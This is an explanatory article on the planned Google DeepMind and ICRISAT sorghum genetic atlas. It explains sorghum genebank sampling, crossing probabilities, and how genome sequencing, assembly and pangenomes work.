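# The Google DeepMind and ICRISAT genetic atlas of sorghum

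## What did Google DeepMind and ICRISAT announce?

The sorghum genetic atlas is a planned open-access catalogue of sorghum genetics that should help plant breeders choose which plants to cross. Google announced the project on 15 October 2026. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and its philanthropic arm, Google.org, are working with the International Crops Research Institute for the Semi-Arid Tropics (ICRISAT) in Hyderabad, India, and two research institutions in the United States. The partners intend to analyse a selection of the sorghum in ICRISAT's genebank, a seed store with more than 44,000 catalogued samples from over 90 countries, and to use machine learning to find pairs of plants worth crossing. The project is still at the research stage, and the press had reported no finished atlas or results by early December 2026.

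Preeti Lobana, Google's country manager for India, and Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, wrote the company's announcement, which covered sorghum along with several other projects. According to NDTV Profit's *From Farmers To Small Businesses*, Google also reported on farm advice by text message in Gujarat, expanded its AI training for teachers and promised $15 million for small businesses. The money goes to The/Nudge, an Indian organisation that will build AI tools to help small firms get loans, find customers and meet regulations. The coverage mentions no other sum, so it gives no figure for the sorghum work.

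### The crop

Sorghum is a cereal grass, related to maize and sugar cane, that copes with heat and drought better than most grains. The oldest archaeological evidence of its use is about 9,000 years old and comes from the Egypt-Sudan border, according to Genesys, an online catalogue of genebank holdings. Sorghum is still grown mainly in dry places. The Crop Trust, an organisation that supports seed collections, describes it as central to food traditions in Nigeria, Sudan and Ethiopia, where people also make drinks from it (burukutu in Nigeria, tella in Ethiopia). In India, where it is called jowar, it is a staple in many states.

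Ibrahim has said that sorghum provides food, fuel and livestock feed for more than 500 million people. That figure includes people who burn the stalks or feed the plant to animals, as well as those who eat the grain.

Commercial growers in temperate countries plant sorghum hybrids that usually serve one purpose (grain, forage or bioenergy), while smallholders in the tropics plant traditional varieties that often serve several. Many of these traditional varieties are highly sensitive to day length, which controls when they flower. SorghumBase's *A Global Sorghum Pangenome Reference Reveals Genetic Variation Underlying Adaptation* treats this split as an obstacle to breeding varieties that do well across many regions. A plant that flowers at the right time at one latitude may flower too early or too late at another, so a breeder who brings in a useful trait from the other group may also bring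 in the wrong flowering time.

Ibrahim also called sorghum an "orphan crop", a common term for a crop that gets much less research than its importance seems to warrant. According to her account in NDTV Profit's *Google DeepMind's Lila Ibrahim Explains How AI Will Help Indian Farmers*, Western priorities shaped much of the existing research, and varieties indigenous to India and Africa got less attention.

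The label has some support. GEMINI, a crop-prediction project with a site at the University of California, Davis, notes that sorghum has not matched maize's productivity gains. UF/IFAS's *How AI Is Changing Plant Breeding* says people have often attributed the slower gains to lower investment. Slow gains alone are weak evidence of neglect, though, because farmers grow much of their sorghum on dry land, where water shortages can limit the yield of even a much improved variety.

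The label also fits the genetics less well than it once did. Nadia Shakoor of the Donald Danforth Plant Science Center in St. Louis led an effort to grow and study 2,000 sorghum varieties from around the world, using drones to track how each one handled drought and other stress. Her team's work contributed to a pangenome, a set of genomes from one species that researchers compare to find DNA that any single genome lacks. Danforth Center's *(Genome Insider) A Spectrum of Sorghum* calls this pangenome the most comprehensive yet for the crop, and anyone can use it for free. The atlas project therefore starts with a good deal of public data.

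### Genes, variants and crosses

A genome is all of an organism's DNA, which can be thought of as a long text in four chemical letters. Sorghum's genome is divided into 10 chromosomes. A gene is a stretch of the text that the plant uses to make a working product, usually a protein. In *Sorghum pan-genome explores the functional utility for genomic-assisted breeding*, Ruperao and Rathore count 34,211 genes in the reference genome, the sequence researchers use as a common standard. Adding DNA from 176 other seed samples raised their total to 35,719, because some plants carry genes the reference lacks.

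A variant is a place where DNA differs between individuals. It can be as small as one letter or as large as a segment containing whole genes. A plant's genotype is the set of variants it carries, and its phenotype is its measurable traits, such as height or yield. Genotype and environment both influence phenotype, so two plants with identical DNA will reach different heights in a wet field and a dry one.

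A made-up example with two genes shows what a cross does. One gene affects height and has a tall and a short version. The other affects resistance to a leaf disease and has a resistant and a susceptible version. Each plant has two copies of every gene, one from each parent. A breeder has a short, susceptible variety and a tall, resistant one, and wants a resistant plant that is also short, so that it does not fall over in the wind.

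To cross the two, the breeder puts pollen from one variety on the flowers of the other. If both varieties breed true, every plant in the first generation inherits one tall and one short copy, and one resistant and one susceptible copy. Suppose that a single tall copy is enough to make a plant tall, and a single resistant copy enough to protect it. Then the whole first generation is tall and resistant, and looks just like one of the parents. The short version is still present, however, and it shows again once these plants pollinate themselves, as sorghum mostly does. A quarter of the second generation gets two short copies. Three quarters get at least one resistant copy. If the plant passes on the two genes independently, the share that is short and resistant is

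1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16.

Only 1/16 of the generation has two copies of the short allele and two of the resistant allele, and so will breed true for both traits. The breeder can expect about six such plants in a hundred.

Combining the good versions of two genes is easy, but yield depends on a great many genes, most of them with small effects. With ten independent genes, only about one in a million second-generation plants, or (1/4)^10, will have two good copies of every gene. Breeders get round this by selecting over several generations, but if neither parent has a useful variant, growing more offspring will hardly ever produce it.

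This is why the choice of parents matters so much. Any two of 44,000 seed samples could in principle be paired, which makes about 968 million combinations, far too many to try. Breeders narrow the choice using experience, records and field trials, and the atlas should help them use DNA as well.

### The plan

Google has described the plan in only a few sentences. The partners will analyze a representative sample of ICRISAT's collection using genetic analysis and machine learning, so that researchers can identify the most promising pairings. The New Indian Express' *Google expands AI initiatives in agriculture, education and small businesses* adds that breeders and researchers worldwide will have open access to the resulting catalogue.

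Genebanks count their holdings in accessions, although NDTV Profit describes the 44,000 as "seeds" and The New Indian Express as "seed varieties". An accession is one catalogued seed sample, usually from one place or one variety, and contains many seeds. Two accessions can turn out to be the same variety collected twice, so the collection may hold fewer than 44,000 distinct varieties. The reported plan does not involve analysing every accession, so how well the atlas covers the world's sorghum will depend on which accessions are sampled.

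The announced atlas covers only sorghum, although some headlines make the project sound bigger. Aryan (2026), in *Google DeepMind ties up with ICRISAT to develop plant genome atlas*, describes a public atlas of promising plant combinations "particularly in sorghum", which could suggest that it includes other crops. Other crops are involved only through a separate three-year postdoctoral fellowship at ICRISAT, which Google DeepMind is funding. Google's similarly named *AlphaGenome Atlas*, which could also cause confusion, is a map of human DNA.

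It is less clear how open the project will be. Coverage of the 15 October announcement describes it as "open-access". NDTV Profit's *AI Regulation Must Balance Safety With Innovation*, which reports an interview Ibrahim gave to the broadcaster NDTV before the announcement, describes it as "an open-source set of AI tools". Open access means that anyone can consult or download a resource, while open source, in its strict sense, means that anyone may inspect, change and share a piece of software's code. A free website that ranked sorghum crosses would count as open access even if Google kept the model behind it private. Both terms may be right if the catalogue is open-access and the tools for working with it are open-source, but Google has not said whether this is the case.

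Ibrahim told NDTV that the project was still in its research stage and that the team was consulting crop breeders regularly so that their needs would shape it from the beginning. She said a catalogue for breeders would come first, and then people would have to develop seeds, plant them and learn from the results. The atlas will not itself be a new variety of sorghum, so it will affect farmers only if breeders use it, their crosses succeed and the seed reaches the market.

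Google contrasts the atlas with traditional methods, which it says can involve "decade-long trial-and-error processes". Ibrahim likewise said that AI could speed up research that might otherwise take more than a decade. Neither statement includes an estimate of the time saved. Both express the partners' hopes, which can't be tested yet because there is no product.

### The partners

Google has named the partners clearly but has been less clear about which partner does what. Some of this is easy to guess, since ICRISAT has the seeds and the breeders and Google DeepMind has experience with machine learning. But the people quoted in the press are senior managers, who talk about aims more than methods. NDTV's *Google DeepMind's Top Voice On How India Is Shaping Global AI* describes Ibrahim's job as helping governments, institutions and society prepare for powerful AI.

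Google DeepMind was already expanding in India before the sorghum project became public. In February 2026, *Accelerating discovery in India through AI-powered science and education* (Hassabis, Ibrahim and Kohli, 2026) introduced a set of collaborations there as part of the company's partnerships with national governments. Google also has farming models in use in India. Unlike the atlas, they use satellite data to describe fields and don't help breeders choose which plants to cross.

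Google.org takes part through its AI Collaborative: Food Security, a funding approach that brings together public bodies, companies, nonprofits and researchers to build AI tools against hunger. NASA Harvest, a member and a food-security consortium led by the University of Maryland, lists three aims for the collaborative: to get further ahead of hunger crises, to prepare food systems for the future and to equip farmers with AI tools. An atlas for breeders fits most naturally under the second aim.

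The Collaborative also supports a separate crop-breeding project that could easily be confused with this one. CGIAR, the international agricultural research partnership to which ICRISAT belongs, joined the Collaborative in March 2026. With Google Research, it aims to build a model that measures crop traits automatically from drone and smartphone pictures of trial fields, which CGIAR (2026) calls a "digital brain". ICRISAT staff attended a meeting in Nairobi to agree on common data standards for the project.

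That project's work on phenotypes could complement the atlas's work on genotypes, because a model that links DNA to traits has to learn from both. The coverage of the atlas does not mention any plan to connect the two projects.

ICRISAT was founded in 1972 under an agreement between the Indian government and CGIAR. It works on farming in the drylands of Asia, sub-Saharan Africa and beyond, which by its own count have about 2.1 billion inhabitants, and it runs breeding programmes for six crops. In its published comment on the atlas, which doesn't discuss method, Stanford Blade, its deputy director general for research and innovation, says he hopes the work will "unlock the global potential of indigenous climate-resilient crops like sorghum".

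The institute's thinking is clearer in a study it published in July 2026 with the German plant research institute IPK and the University of Queensland. IT-Online's *Pangenetics meets AI-powered prediction to boost crop design* (2026) summarises the argument. Breeders can already predict traits statistically from DNA, but these predictions often overlook the biology that links traits, for instance when raising yield lowers grain quality. Laboratory experiments can show what a gene does, but researchers have often confirmed the results in only a few kinds of plant and a few environments.

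The study proposes feeding both what biologists know about genes and the diversity in genebanks into AI prediction models. The atlas would use much the same inputs. But the study is a roadmap, not the design of the atlas, and Raman Babu, who directs ICRISAT's crop improvement research, described its ideas as still moving from theory to practice.

The Indian news service KNN Bureau names the two American partners as the HudsonAlpha Institute for Biotechnology and the University of Washington. HudsonAlpha, a nonprofit genomics institute in Alabama, supplied genetic data for the sorghum pangenome and worked with Colorado State University, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and others on an improved reference genome for a widely used sorghum variety. It would be an obvious choice to read and assemble DNA for the new project, though Google has not said that this is its role. The coverage does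 not identify the University of Washington research group or its task.

### Details still missing

Coverage up to early December 2026 leaves out most of what an outside scientist would need in order to judge the project:

- The model. Google DeepMind has not said whether it will build a new one for sorghum or adapt one that it already has, or what data besides DNA the model will learn from.
- The size of the sample. "Representative" could describe a few hundred accessions or several thousand, and the partners have not explained how they will choose them or how much of each genome they will read.
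- The traits. Ibrahim has mentioned resistance to drought and disease, but these are goals and not yet measurements. Drought resistance might mean yield in a dry year, deep roots or leaves that stay green late in the season, and the best parents for one may be poor parents for another.
- New field trials. The partners may plan to grow and measure the sampled plants, or to rely on records that ICRISAT already has. This could matter as much as the choice of model, since predictions about traits can only be as good as the measurements behind them.
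- The budget. There is no figure for Google.org's contribution to the atlas or for Google DeepMind's.
- The dates. The fellowship will last three years, but the atlas has no public release date, and the length of the one says nothing certain about the other.
- The licence. "Free" and "open-access" do not settle whether a seed company may build a commercial variety on the catalogue, or whether other researchers may copy the data and train their own models on it.

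## What is in ICRISAT's seed collection, and how is a representative sample chosen?

ICRISAT keeps its main genebank at Patancheru, near Hyderabad. By ICRISAT's 2026 count, it holds 44,469 sorghum accessions, about a third of its 132,188 accessions of all crops. Staff store seed for distribution at 4°C and a long-term set at −20°C in vacuum-packed foil, where it should stay alive for more than 50 years. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault in Norway holds a backup of most of the genebank.

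An accession can be useful without further breeding. IS 33844 became the Indian variety Parbhani Moti, which *Variation for Photoperiod and Temperature Sensitivity in the Global Mini Core Collection* describes as the most popular drought-tolerant sorghum for fields that depend on moisture left in the soil after the rains. Across all its crops, ICRISAT counts 114 accessions that countries have released directly as varieties, and another 1,305 varieties that were bred using its seed or breeding lines.

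Most of the genebank consists of landraces, traditional varieties that farmers in one region have shaped by choosing which seed to sow again. In 2022 ICRISAT reported that its collection was nearly 81% landraces, 17% breeding material and just over 2% wild or weedy relatives. Those figures cover all eleven crops, so sorghum's may differ. Wild sorghum is scarce in genebanks generally. In a survey of 38 genebanks with 217,679 accessions, only about 1% were wild (Bramel, Kresovich and Giovannini, 2022, *Global Strategy for the Conservation and Use of Sorghum Genetic Resources*). This scarcity is unfortunate for breeders, because the crop's closest wild relatives cross freely with it.

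*Assessment of genetic diversity in three subsets* (Grenier, Bramel-Cox and colleagues, 2000) classifies 22,473 of ICRISAT's sorghum landraces by origin and type. About 70% came from Africa and 28% from Asia. Botanists divide cultivated sorghum into five main races and ten intermediate forms, mostly by the shape of the grain and the head. Caudatum (4,893 landraces), durra (4,545) and guinea (3,907) were the most common of the main races, while bicolor (718) and kafir (520) were much rarer.

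### What the records contain

Genebanks keep passport data, which describe where an accession came from and what kind of plant it is, and characterisation data, which describe how it looked when staff grew it. Between 1975 and 1996, ICRISAT staff recorded 18 traits for the landraces, including flowering date, height, head size, and grain colour and weight. They measured flowering and height in two seasons because sorghum responds strongly to day length. The average landrace flowered after 97 days and grew to 3.4 metres in the rainy season, when days are longer, but flowered after 73 days and grew to 2.2 metres in the dry season.

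The 18 traits do not include grain yield or drought resistance, which breeders using the atlas will probably care about most. Researchers have tested only a small part of the collection for such traits, in separate trials.

### How big is the collection?

The Crop Trust's *Global strategy for the conservation and use of sorghum genetic resources* (2025) lists 45,397 accessions for ICRISAT and 47,412 for the US Department of Agriculture, which has the largest collection. Together they hold more than a third of the estimated 260,000 accessions worldwide. Bramel and colleagues report that both have passport and characterisation data for over 97% of their sorghum. The American genebanks in their survey, of which the US one is by far the largest, had not classified 30,079 of their 55,133 accessions by type, such as landrace or breeding line.

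The world total overstates the diversity in storage, because genebanks have exchanged seed for decades. The Indian Institute of Millets Research, for example, found that India's national genebank and ICRISAT also held 15–20% of its collection. In 2007 experts made it a priority to measure the overlap between the major collections, but nobody had done so when Bramel and colleagues wrote.

Published counts for ICRISAT alone also disagree. Growth explains the older, lower ones, such as the 39,234 that Upadhyaya, Reddy and colleagues (2017), in *Status, genetic diversity and gaps in sorghum germplasm from South Asia*, reported. It can't explain why the Crop Trust's figure for 2025 is higher than ICRISAT's for 2026, or why Genesys' *Genebank details* has 49,951. Comparing the Genesys figures with ICRISAT's own, crop by crop, gives a clue:

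| Crop | ICRISAT's count | Genesys | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorghum | 44,469 | 49,951 | 5,482 |
| Pearl millet | 25,837 | 30,532 | 4,695 |
| Groundnut | 15,613 | 21,530 | 5,917 |
| Pigeonpea | 13,617 | 13,761 | 144 |
| Chickpea | 20,838 | 20,838 | 0 |

ICRISAT also has regional genebanks in Africa, including one at Niamey in Niger. Nearly all of the extra records are for sorghum, pearl millet and groundnut, which are major crops in that part of Africa. None are for chickpea, which is not a major crop there. Genesys may therefore be including African stocks that ICRISAT leaves out of its headline figure, and some of these could be duplicates of accessions at Patancheru. This is only an inference from the numbers. The discrepancy matters little for the atlas, which will cover only a sample of the collection.

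### Drawing a core and a mini-core

Growing and measuring 44,000 accessions side by side would be very expensive. In 1984 Otto Frankel proposed that genebanks select a "core collection", a much smaller set that keeps as much of the diversity as possible. A core usually contains about 10% of the accessions, and a mini-core about 10% of the core. ICRISAT's sorghum core has 2,247 accessions and its mini-core has 242.

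The first step is to decide which accessions are eligible. *Core collection of sorghum* (Grenier, Hamon and Bramel-Cox, 2001) started with about 36,000 accessions and considered only landraces from between 40°N and 40°S with complete records, which left 22,473. Landraces with incomplete records were excluded even if they were genetically unusual.

The next step is to group the accessions so that the most common type doesn't dominate the sample. In the first part of the same project, Grenier, Bramel-Cox and Hamon (2001) used flowering date and height to sort the sorghums into four groups by their response to day length.

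Then the researchers have to decide how many to take from each group. They can take the same number from every group, or a number in proportion to the group's size, or a number in proportion to the logarithm of its size. With the logarithmic rule, a group of N_i accessions gets

n_i = n × log N_i / (log N_1 + log N_2 + …)

places in a sample of n. Suppose there are three groups, of 10,000, 1,000 and 100 accessions, and 90 places. Equal shares would give 30 places each. Proportional shares would give about 81, 8 and 1, so that a single accession would stand for the whole of the smallest group. The logarithms (to base 10) are 4, 3 and 2, so the logarithmic rule gives 40, 30 and 20. Grenier's team chose this rule for ICRISAT's core because it captured the widest range of responses to day length, and then picked accessions at random within each group.

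The core was too large for many users, so a team led by Hari Upadhyaya reduced it further. *Developing a mini core collection of sorghum for diversified utilization of germplasm* (Upadhyaya, Pundir and colleagues, 2009) reports that the team grew the whole core in the 2004–05 post-rainy season and recorded 21 traits. They included three standard varieties as controls, which helps researchers correct for better and worse patches of soil.

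They used these measurements to calculate how different each pair of accessions was. In such work, researchers first put the traits on a common scale so that height in centimetres does not outweigh grain size in millimetres. A clustering procedure can then join the two most similar accessions, then the next most similar accessions or groups, and so on. Upadhyaya's team formed 21 clusters and took about 10% of the accessions from each, with at least one per cluster.

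Finally, they compared the mini-core with the core on geographical origin, race, the average and spread of each trait, and the correlations between traits, and concluded that it was representative. The mini-core has since been useful for trials that would be impractical on the full collection. *Multi Trait Diverse Germplasm Sources from Mini Core Collection for Sorghum Improvement* (2019), for instance, evaluates all 242 accessions for yield, maturity and seed weight to find parents with several good traits.

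However, the check was against the core, where the logarithmic rule by design gives small groups a larger share than they have in the full collection. Kafir makes up 2.3% of the 22,473 landraces but 8.7% of the mini-core, while durra falls from 20% to 12%. This is sensible if the aim is to cover the full range of sorghum, but it makes the mini-core a poor guide to how common a trait is in the collection. The atlas partners have promised a "representative" sample without saying whether they want it to represent the range of sorghum or the proportions in the collection.

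Traits are also an indirect guide to DNA. In *Assessment of Genetic Diversity in Three Subsets*, Grenier, Deu and Kresovich (2000) compared three samples of about 200 landraces each at 15 places in the genome. One was drawn at random within day-length groups, one was chosen to maximise the spread of measured traits, and K.E. Prasada Rao, formerly ICRISAT's senior botanist, chose the third from his own knowledge of the collection. All three had similar genetic diversity, and each contained 71–76% of the 206 rare alleles (alleles are alternative versions of a stretch of DNA). However, the team genotyped only the sampled plants, so the percentages leave out any allele that all three samples missed.

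### The odds of missing a rare allele

How much a random sample misses is easy to calculate. Sorghum mostly pollinates itself, so the two copies of a gene in an inbred line are normally the same, and each line gives one chance of finding an allele. If a fraction p of the lines carry it, the chance that a randomly drawn line does not is 1 − p, and the chance that n lines all lack it is

(1 − p)^n.

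A random sample the size of the mini-core would miss an allele found in 1% of lines about 9% of the time, since 0.99^242 ≈ 0.09. The chance of missing an allele found in 0.1% of lines is 78%. That falls to 14% with 1,984 lines, the size of one existing sorghum sequencing panel, and to 5% with about 3,000 lines. About 44 of ICRISAT's accessions would still carry an allele this rare, which is more than enough for a breeder who knew which accessions they were.

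Stratified sampling, which means sampling each group separately, can improve these odds a lot if the allele is concentrated in a small group and that group is oversampled. For example, suppose 40 accessions in a collection of 40,000 carry a useful allele, and all 40 are in a group of 400 from one highland area. The allele's frequency is 0.1% overall but 10% within the group. A proportional sample of 242 would include only two or three accessions from the group and would miss the allele 73–81% of the time, hardly better than a random draw. Including 20 accessions from the group would reduce the chance of missing it to 0.9^20, or 12%. If the 40 carriers were spread evenly over the whole collection, stratifying would make no difference.

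Rare but useful alleles are hard to capture in a sample because nobody knows in advance which group contains them. Resistance to a local disease may well be concentrated where the disease is common, but it can't be predicted from grain colour or plant height. The sample also needs enough carriers to measure an allele's effect. A panel of 1,984 lines would contain on average two carriers of an allele with a frequency of 0.1%, which is too few to separate its effect from that of other differences between the plants.

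A small sample is therefore most useful as a starting point for searching the whole collection. When a mini-core accession does well in a trial, breeders can go back to the genebank for others from the same area or with similar DNA, or use DNA to predict which untested accessions are worth testing.

### Gaps in the records, and in the seed

Going back to the collection for similar accessions requires good records, and ICRISAT's are more complete than most. Genesys scores the completeness of passport data from 0 to 10. ICRISAT's accessions of all crops average 8.59, while the Crop Trust reports a median of 6 for sorghum across genebanks. But the score only measures whether the right fields are filled in, so a record with a high score can still be misleading. Bramel and colleagues note that the recorded country of origin is sometimes just the donor's country. For about 30% of the accessions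 that databases attribute to India, the listed origin is ICRISAT itself.

Some collections have too many gaps in their records for researchers to group accessions by region, the usual method. *Evaluation of genetic diversity, agronomic traits, and anthracnose resistance* describes a core set of Sudanese sorghum in the US collection. The collection site was unknown for 66% of the accessions, and another 24% had come from a single research station, so the researchers grouped them by DNA instead and found five populations. DNA can partly make up for missing records in this way, and the atlas could do the same on a larger scale.

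Westengen and colleagues (2014), in work reviewed by Bramel and colleagues, found that the genetic structure of African sorghum followed social and cultural divisions more closely than distance or climate. Farmers tend to exchange seed within their own communities, so two neighbouring villages may grow quite different sorghums. A sample stratified by country or latitude could easily miss these differences, even if the collection's records were complete.

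A sample can include only plants that someone has collected. Genesys' *Sorghum core collection* (2019) notes that ICRISAT had too little sorghum from China and of the race bicolor, but many near-duplicates among the races caudatum and durra. The 2021 survey found that many of the gaps experts had identified in West and Central Africa and South Sudan in 2007 remained. More than 60% of the institutions surveyed did not make their data public, and for some tasks, such as recording seed health, about 40% of genebanks used only paper.

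Google.org is paying for some of the repair work. In early 2026 the Crop Trust announced Securing Our Seeds, a project with $2 million from the same AI Collaborative that supports the atlas. It will help ten national genebanks in the Global South adopt open-source record-keeping software, put their collections on Genesys and train their staff (Rabil, 2026, *Crop Trust Leverages Google.org Support for Digital Innovation in Food Security*). The Crop Trust will also study whether AI could give early warning where crop diversity is disappearing from farms and the wild.

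In December 2025 ICRISAT hosted a five-day course where 18 scientists from 12 African and Asian countries learned to link DNA data to these records, according to Farmers Review Africa's *Africa, Asia Scientists Trained in Digital Sequence Information and Genomic Data Integration*. They practised the whole process, from extracting DNA to adding the results to a genebank database.

The Crop Trust project is for national genebanks, so it will not directly improve the ICRISAT records behind the atlas. But if any of the ten genebanks hold sorghum, better catalogues would make it easier to see which landraces ICRISAT lacks.

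## How are seed samples turned into a genetic atlas?

The atlas partners have not described their laboratory procedure, but HudsonAlpha recently carried out most of the likely steps for another sorghum project. In *A sorghum pangenome reference improves global crop trait discovery*, Morris, Harder and colleagues (2026) assembled 33 sorghum genomes in full and read the DNA of 1,984 cultivars and landraces in less detail. HudsonAlpha and the US Department of Energy's Joint Genome Institute did the sequencing. Two of the paper's authors work at ICRISAT.

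### From seedlings to DNA reads

Morris's team first grew seedlings and kept them in the dark for 24–30 hours to get more and better DNA. They then cut about 50 grams of young leaf and froze it in liquid nitrogen within a minute. They ground the leaves to powder and used detergent and solvents to separate the DNA from the rest of the cell. Gentle handling matters because long DNA molecules break easily and some sequencing machines need long pieces.

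Errors can enter at this stage. The seeds in one accession may differ genetically, especially if it is a landrace. Pooling DNA from several seedlings mixes their differences, while sampling one plant misses variants that only the others carry. Records can also be wrong. When databases disagreed about a plant's origin or type and the team couldn't resolve the conflict, it kept both entries.

Sequencing machines read DNA in fragments. The short-read machines in this project read 150 letters from each end of a fragment. The long reads averaged between about 7,000 and 21,000 letters, depending on the plant. Short reads are cheap and accurate, but they are hard to place in the genome when they come from repeated sequences. About 65% of sorghum's DNA, according to the Salk Institute, consists of transposable elements, which are stretches of DNA that have copied themselves around the genome. A short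 read from one of them may match hundreds of places. A long read can span the whole repeat and include unique DNA on either side.

Because the fragments are a random sample, a laboratory has to read each genome many times over. With N reads of L letters from a genome of G letters, the average depth is

c = N × L / G.

Sorghum's genome has about 700 million letters. The median depth in the panel of 1,984 was about 43, which takes roughly 100 million pairs of short reads per plant. If the reads fall at random, the chance that exactly k of them cover a particular letter is

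c^k × e^(−c) / k!

Morris's team required at least eight reads at a position. At an average depth of 14 reads, about 3% of positions would have fewer, and at an average depth of 5, about 87% would. The actual losses would be somewhat larger because some DNA is harder to sequence.

The atlas partners will have to balance sequencing depth against the number of accessions, since the same amount of sequencing covers three times as many accessions at a depth of 14 as at 43. Software can fill in missing DNA letters by comparing a plant with similar ones, but this method, called imputation, is least reliable for rare variants.

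### Assembling a genome

Software assembles a genome by joining overlapping long reads into continuous stretches called contigs. Sometimes it joins two stretches that are not neighbours. Morris's team looked for these misjoins by checking the contigs against 32,400 unique marker sequences and 12,641 genes from existing sorghum genomes. The team used the same markers to put the contigs in order along the ten chromosomes. It then compared each assembly with short reads to correct wrong, missing or extra letters.

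Morris and colleagues' supplement gives the number of corrections for each genome. Six of them, in order of read length, show how much the raw material matters:

| Line | Average long read (letters) | Misjoins found | Small errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTx642 | 7,024 | 16 | 7,292 |
| IS 6705 | 10,065 | 3 | 3,750 |
| BTx623 | 11,008 | 9 | 2,697 |
| IS 7173 | 14,797 | 2 | 2,881 |
| Kamjin | 16,316 | 1 | 2,083 |
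| Wray | 21,161 | 0 | 2,050 |

Longer reads generally went with fewer mistakes, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of read length, because the team also used different assembly software for some lines and a newer, more accurate kind of long read for Wray. Even the 7,292 corrections in BTx642 amount to about one per 93,000 letters. Some errors will have survived in repeats, where the short reads used for checking are hard to place.

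The assemblies also vary in completeness. The team could assign at least 98% of the sequence to a chromosome for 30 of the 33 genomes, but only 90% for the accession IS 11257.

The most important assembly is the new version of BTx623, the American breeding line that has served as sorghum's reference since 2009. The previous version, from 2013, had 4,783 contigs, and the new one has 34. Most of the improvement is in repetitive DNA. By a standard check, the new version contains 99.7% of the genes that nearly all related plants share, up from 98.3%.

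The new version also corrects several segments that were in the wrong place or the wrong way round, and clarifies the position of *Maturity1*, a gene that affects flowering time. Breeders often follow a gene through several generations by testing for variants close to it, so they need to know what is actually near it.

### Calling variants and finding genes

Assembling thousands of genomes in full would be expensive, so projects usually assemble a few and use them as references for the rest. Software aligns each short read to the place where it best matches a reference. A second program, called a variant caller, then combines the reads to work out where the plant differs from the reference (Carroll and Chang, 2020, *Improving the Accuracy of Genomic Analysis with DeepVariant 1.0*). If 40 reads cover a position and all have a T where the reference has a C, the plant almost certainly has a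 T. If only two of the 40 have a T, those two Ts are probably sequencing errors.

Stricter thresholds remove more false variants but also miss more real ones. Besides the minimum depth, Morris's team required at least four reads with the alternative letter and discarded variants close to certain repeats. For most analyses, it also kept only variants with a frequency above 0.1%, which left 36,061,325 single-letter variants. A variant found in a single inbred line out of 1,984 has a frequency of only 0.05%, so this filter removes it. Many such variants will be errors, but some will be the rare alleles that people search genebanks to find.

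Variants are harder to identify in plants than in humans. *Comparison of Read Mapping and Variant Calling Tools* notes that many variant callers were designed for human DNA, while plant genomes often have more repeats and larger structural differences. Long reads solve only part of the problem. In tests of long-read variant calling on human and plant genomes, *Benchmarking long-read variant calling in diploid and polyploid genomes* found that most errors came from differences between the reference and the sampled genome, including missing sequences.

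Finding the genes, called annotation, is a separate step. Cells copy active genes into RNA, so researchers sequence RNA to see which parts of the genome are in use. Morris's team did this for 685 samples, including roots, stems, leaves, flowers, developing grain and seedlings short of water. The team predicted genes in each genome separately, then used the well-supported ones to search the other genomes for genes it had missed. Without that search, a gene the software overlooked in one line would appear to be missing from that line.

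The number of genes found still depends on the method. Morris's team found an average of about 30,000 genes per genome, while another group found about 41,000 in each of ten other sorghum genomes using a different method. Most of the genes that the second group found beyond those in BTx623 had a very simple structure, and only about 30% had support from RNA or from similar genes elsewhere. A claim that one variety has thousands of genes another lacks therefore means little unless researchers used the same method on both.

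### What a single reference hides

Suppose the reference has three neighbouring genes, A, B and D, and a landrace also has gene C between B and D, which protects it against a disease. A laboratory sequences the landrace to a depth of 40 and aligns the reads to the reference. The reads from A, B and D align, and the variant caller lists every difference in those genes. The reads from C match nothing in the reference, so the software sets them aside, and the list of variants the breeder receives does not include gene C.

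The problem can be worse if C began as a copy of B and still resembles it. The reads from C may then align to B, which ends up with 80 reads instead of 40. Wherever the two genes differ, half the reads have one letter and half have the other. The software reports that the plant has inherited two different versions of B, although the plant is inbred and has only one.

A pangenome corrects this by including the landrace's own assembly. Researchers can combine the assemblies into a graph, where shared DNA forms a single path that splits wherever the plants differ. One branch runs from B straight to D, and the other passes through C. Reads from C can now align to the second branch, and researchers can check any other sequenced plant for the gene by looking for reads that align there.

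The opposite mistake can also happen, where a plant seems to have a gene that it lacks. The line SC 971 is missing three genes from a cluster of similar ones on chromosome 4. When Morris and colleagues aligned its reads to BTx623 alone, the software mostly reported that SC 971 had the normal reference version of all three, probably because reads from similar genes had aligned there. When they used the graph, the software correctly reported no data for the three genes.

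### The 2026 pangenome

The 33 assembled lines include four that geneticists already use as models, nine chosen to span the diversity of the larger panel, and 20 cultivars that matter to breeders. Together they contain nearly twice as much distinct sequence as BTx623 alone. Comparing them revealed 325 large structural variants and 26 inversions (segments that run in the opposite direction), each inversion more than a million letters long. The Salk Institute describes a separate pangenome of American lines whose legal protection has expired. It contains more than 6,000 gene families that BTx623 lacks.

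About 70% of the genes Morris's team found belong to families present in all 33 lines, and another 10% to families present in more than 90% of them. The remaining fifth includes some of the most useful genes. *LGS1*, for example, varies between lines and affects resistance to *Striga*, a parasitic weed that attacks sorghum's roots. Mutations in this gene make the plant resistant, so a breeder may want a line in which the gene is missing.

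Whenever researchers add a new genome, they have to rebuild the graph and align all the reads again, which takes a lot of computing for 1,984 plants. Morris's team therefore used a shortcut that needs no alignment for regions of particular interest. It cut each of the 33 versions of a region into overlapping 80-letter pieces, known as k-mers. It kept only the pieces that could tell the versions apart, discarding any that occurred elsewhere in the genome or in all 33 versions. Then it counted exact matches to these pieces in each plant's short reads. A plant whose reads match the pieces from one version almost certainly has that version.

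The shortcut works only for versions that someone has already assembled. A random set of 33 lines would have an 18% chance of missing a structural variant carried by 5% of lines (0.95^33), and a 72% chance of missing one carried by 1%. These figures are only a rough guide, because Morris's team chose its lines for diversity and importance rather than at random.

### How sorghum stopped dropping its seed

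Wild sorghum scatters its seed when ripe, while cultivated sorghum keeps it until harvest. Changes in a gene called *SHATTERING1* cause much of this difference. Geneticists already knew of three non-shattering versions of the gene. Each most resembles the working gene in wild sorghum from a different country (Tanzania, Nigeria or Kenya), which had led researchers to suggest that people domesticated the crop more than once.

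Morris and colleagues found that the three versions of the gene differ more than anyone had realised. One lacks 2,259 DNA letters. Another has a change that probably affects how the cell processes the gene's RNA. The third has many changes to the protein and an insertion of 7,856 letters, part of which exactly copies 2,161 nearby letters. Researchers had studied this gene closely for years without noticing the insertion, because short reads can't distinguish two identical stretches.

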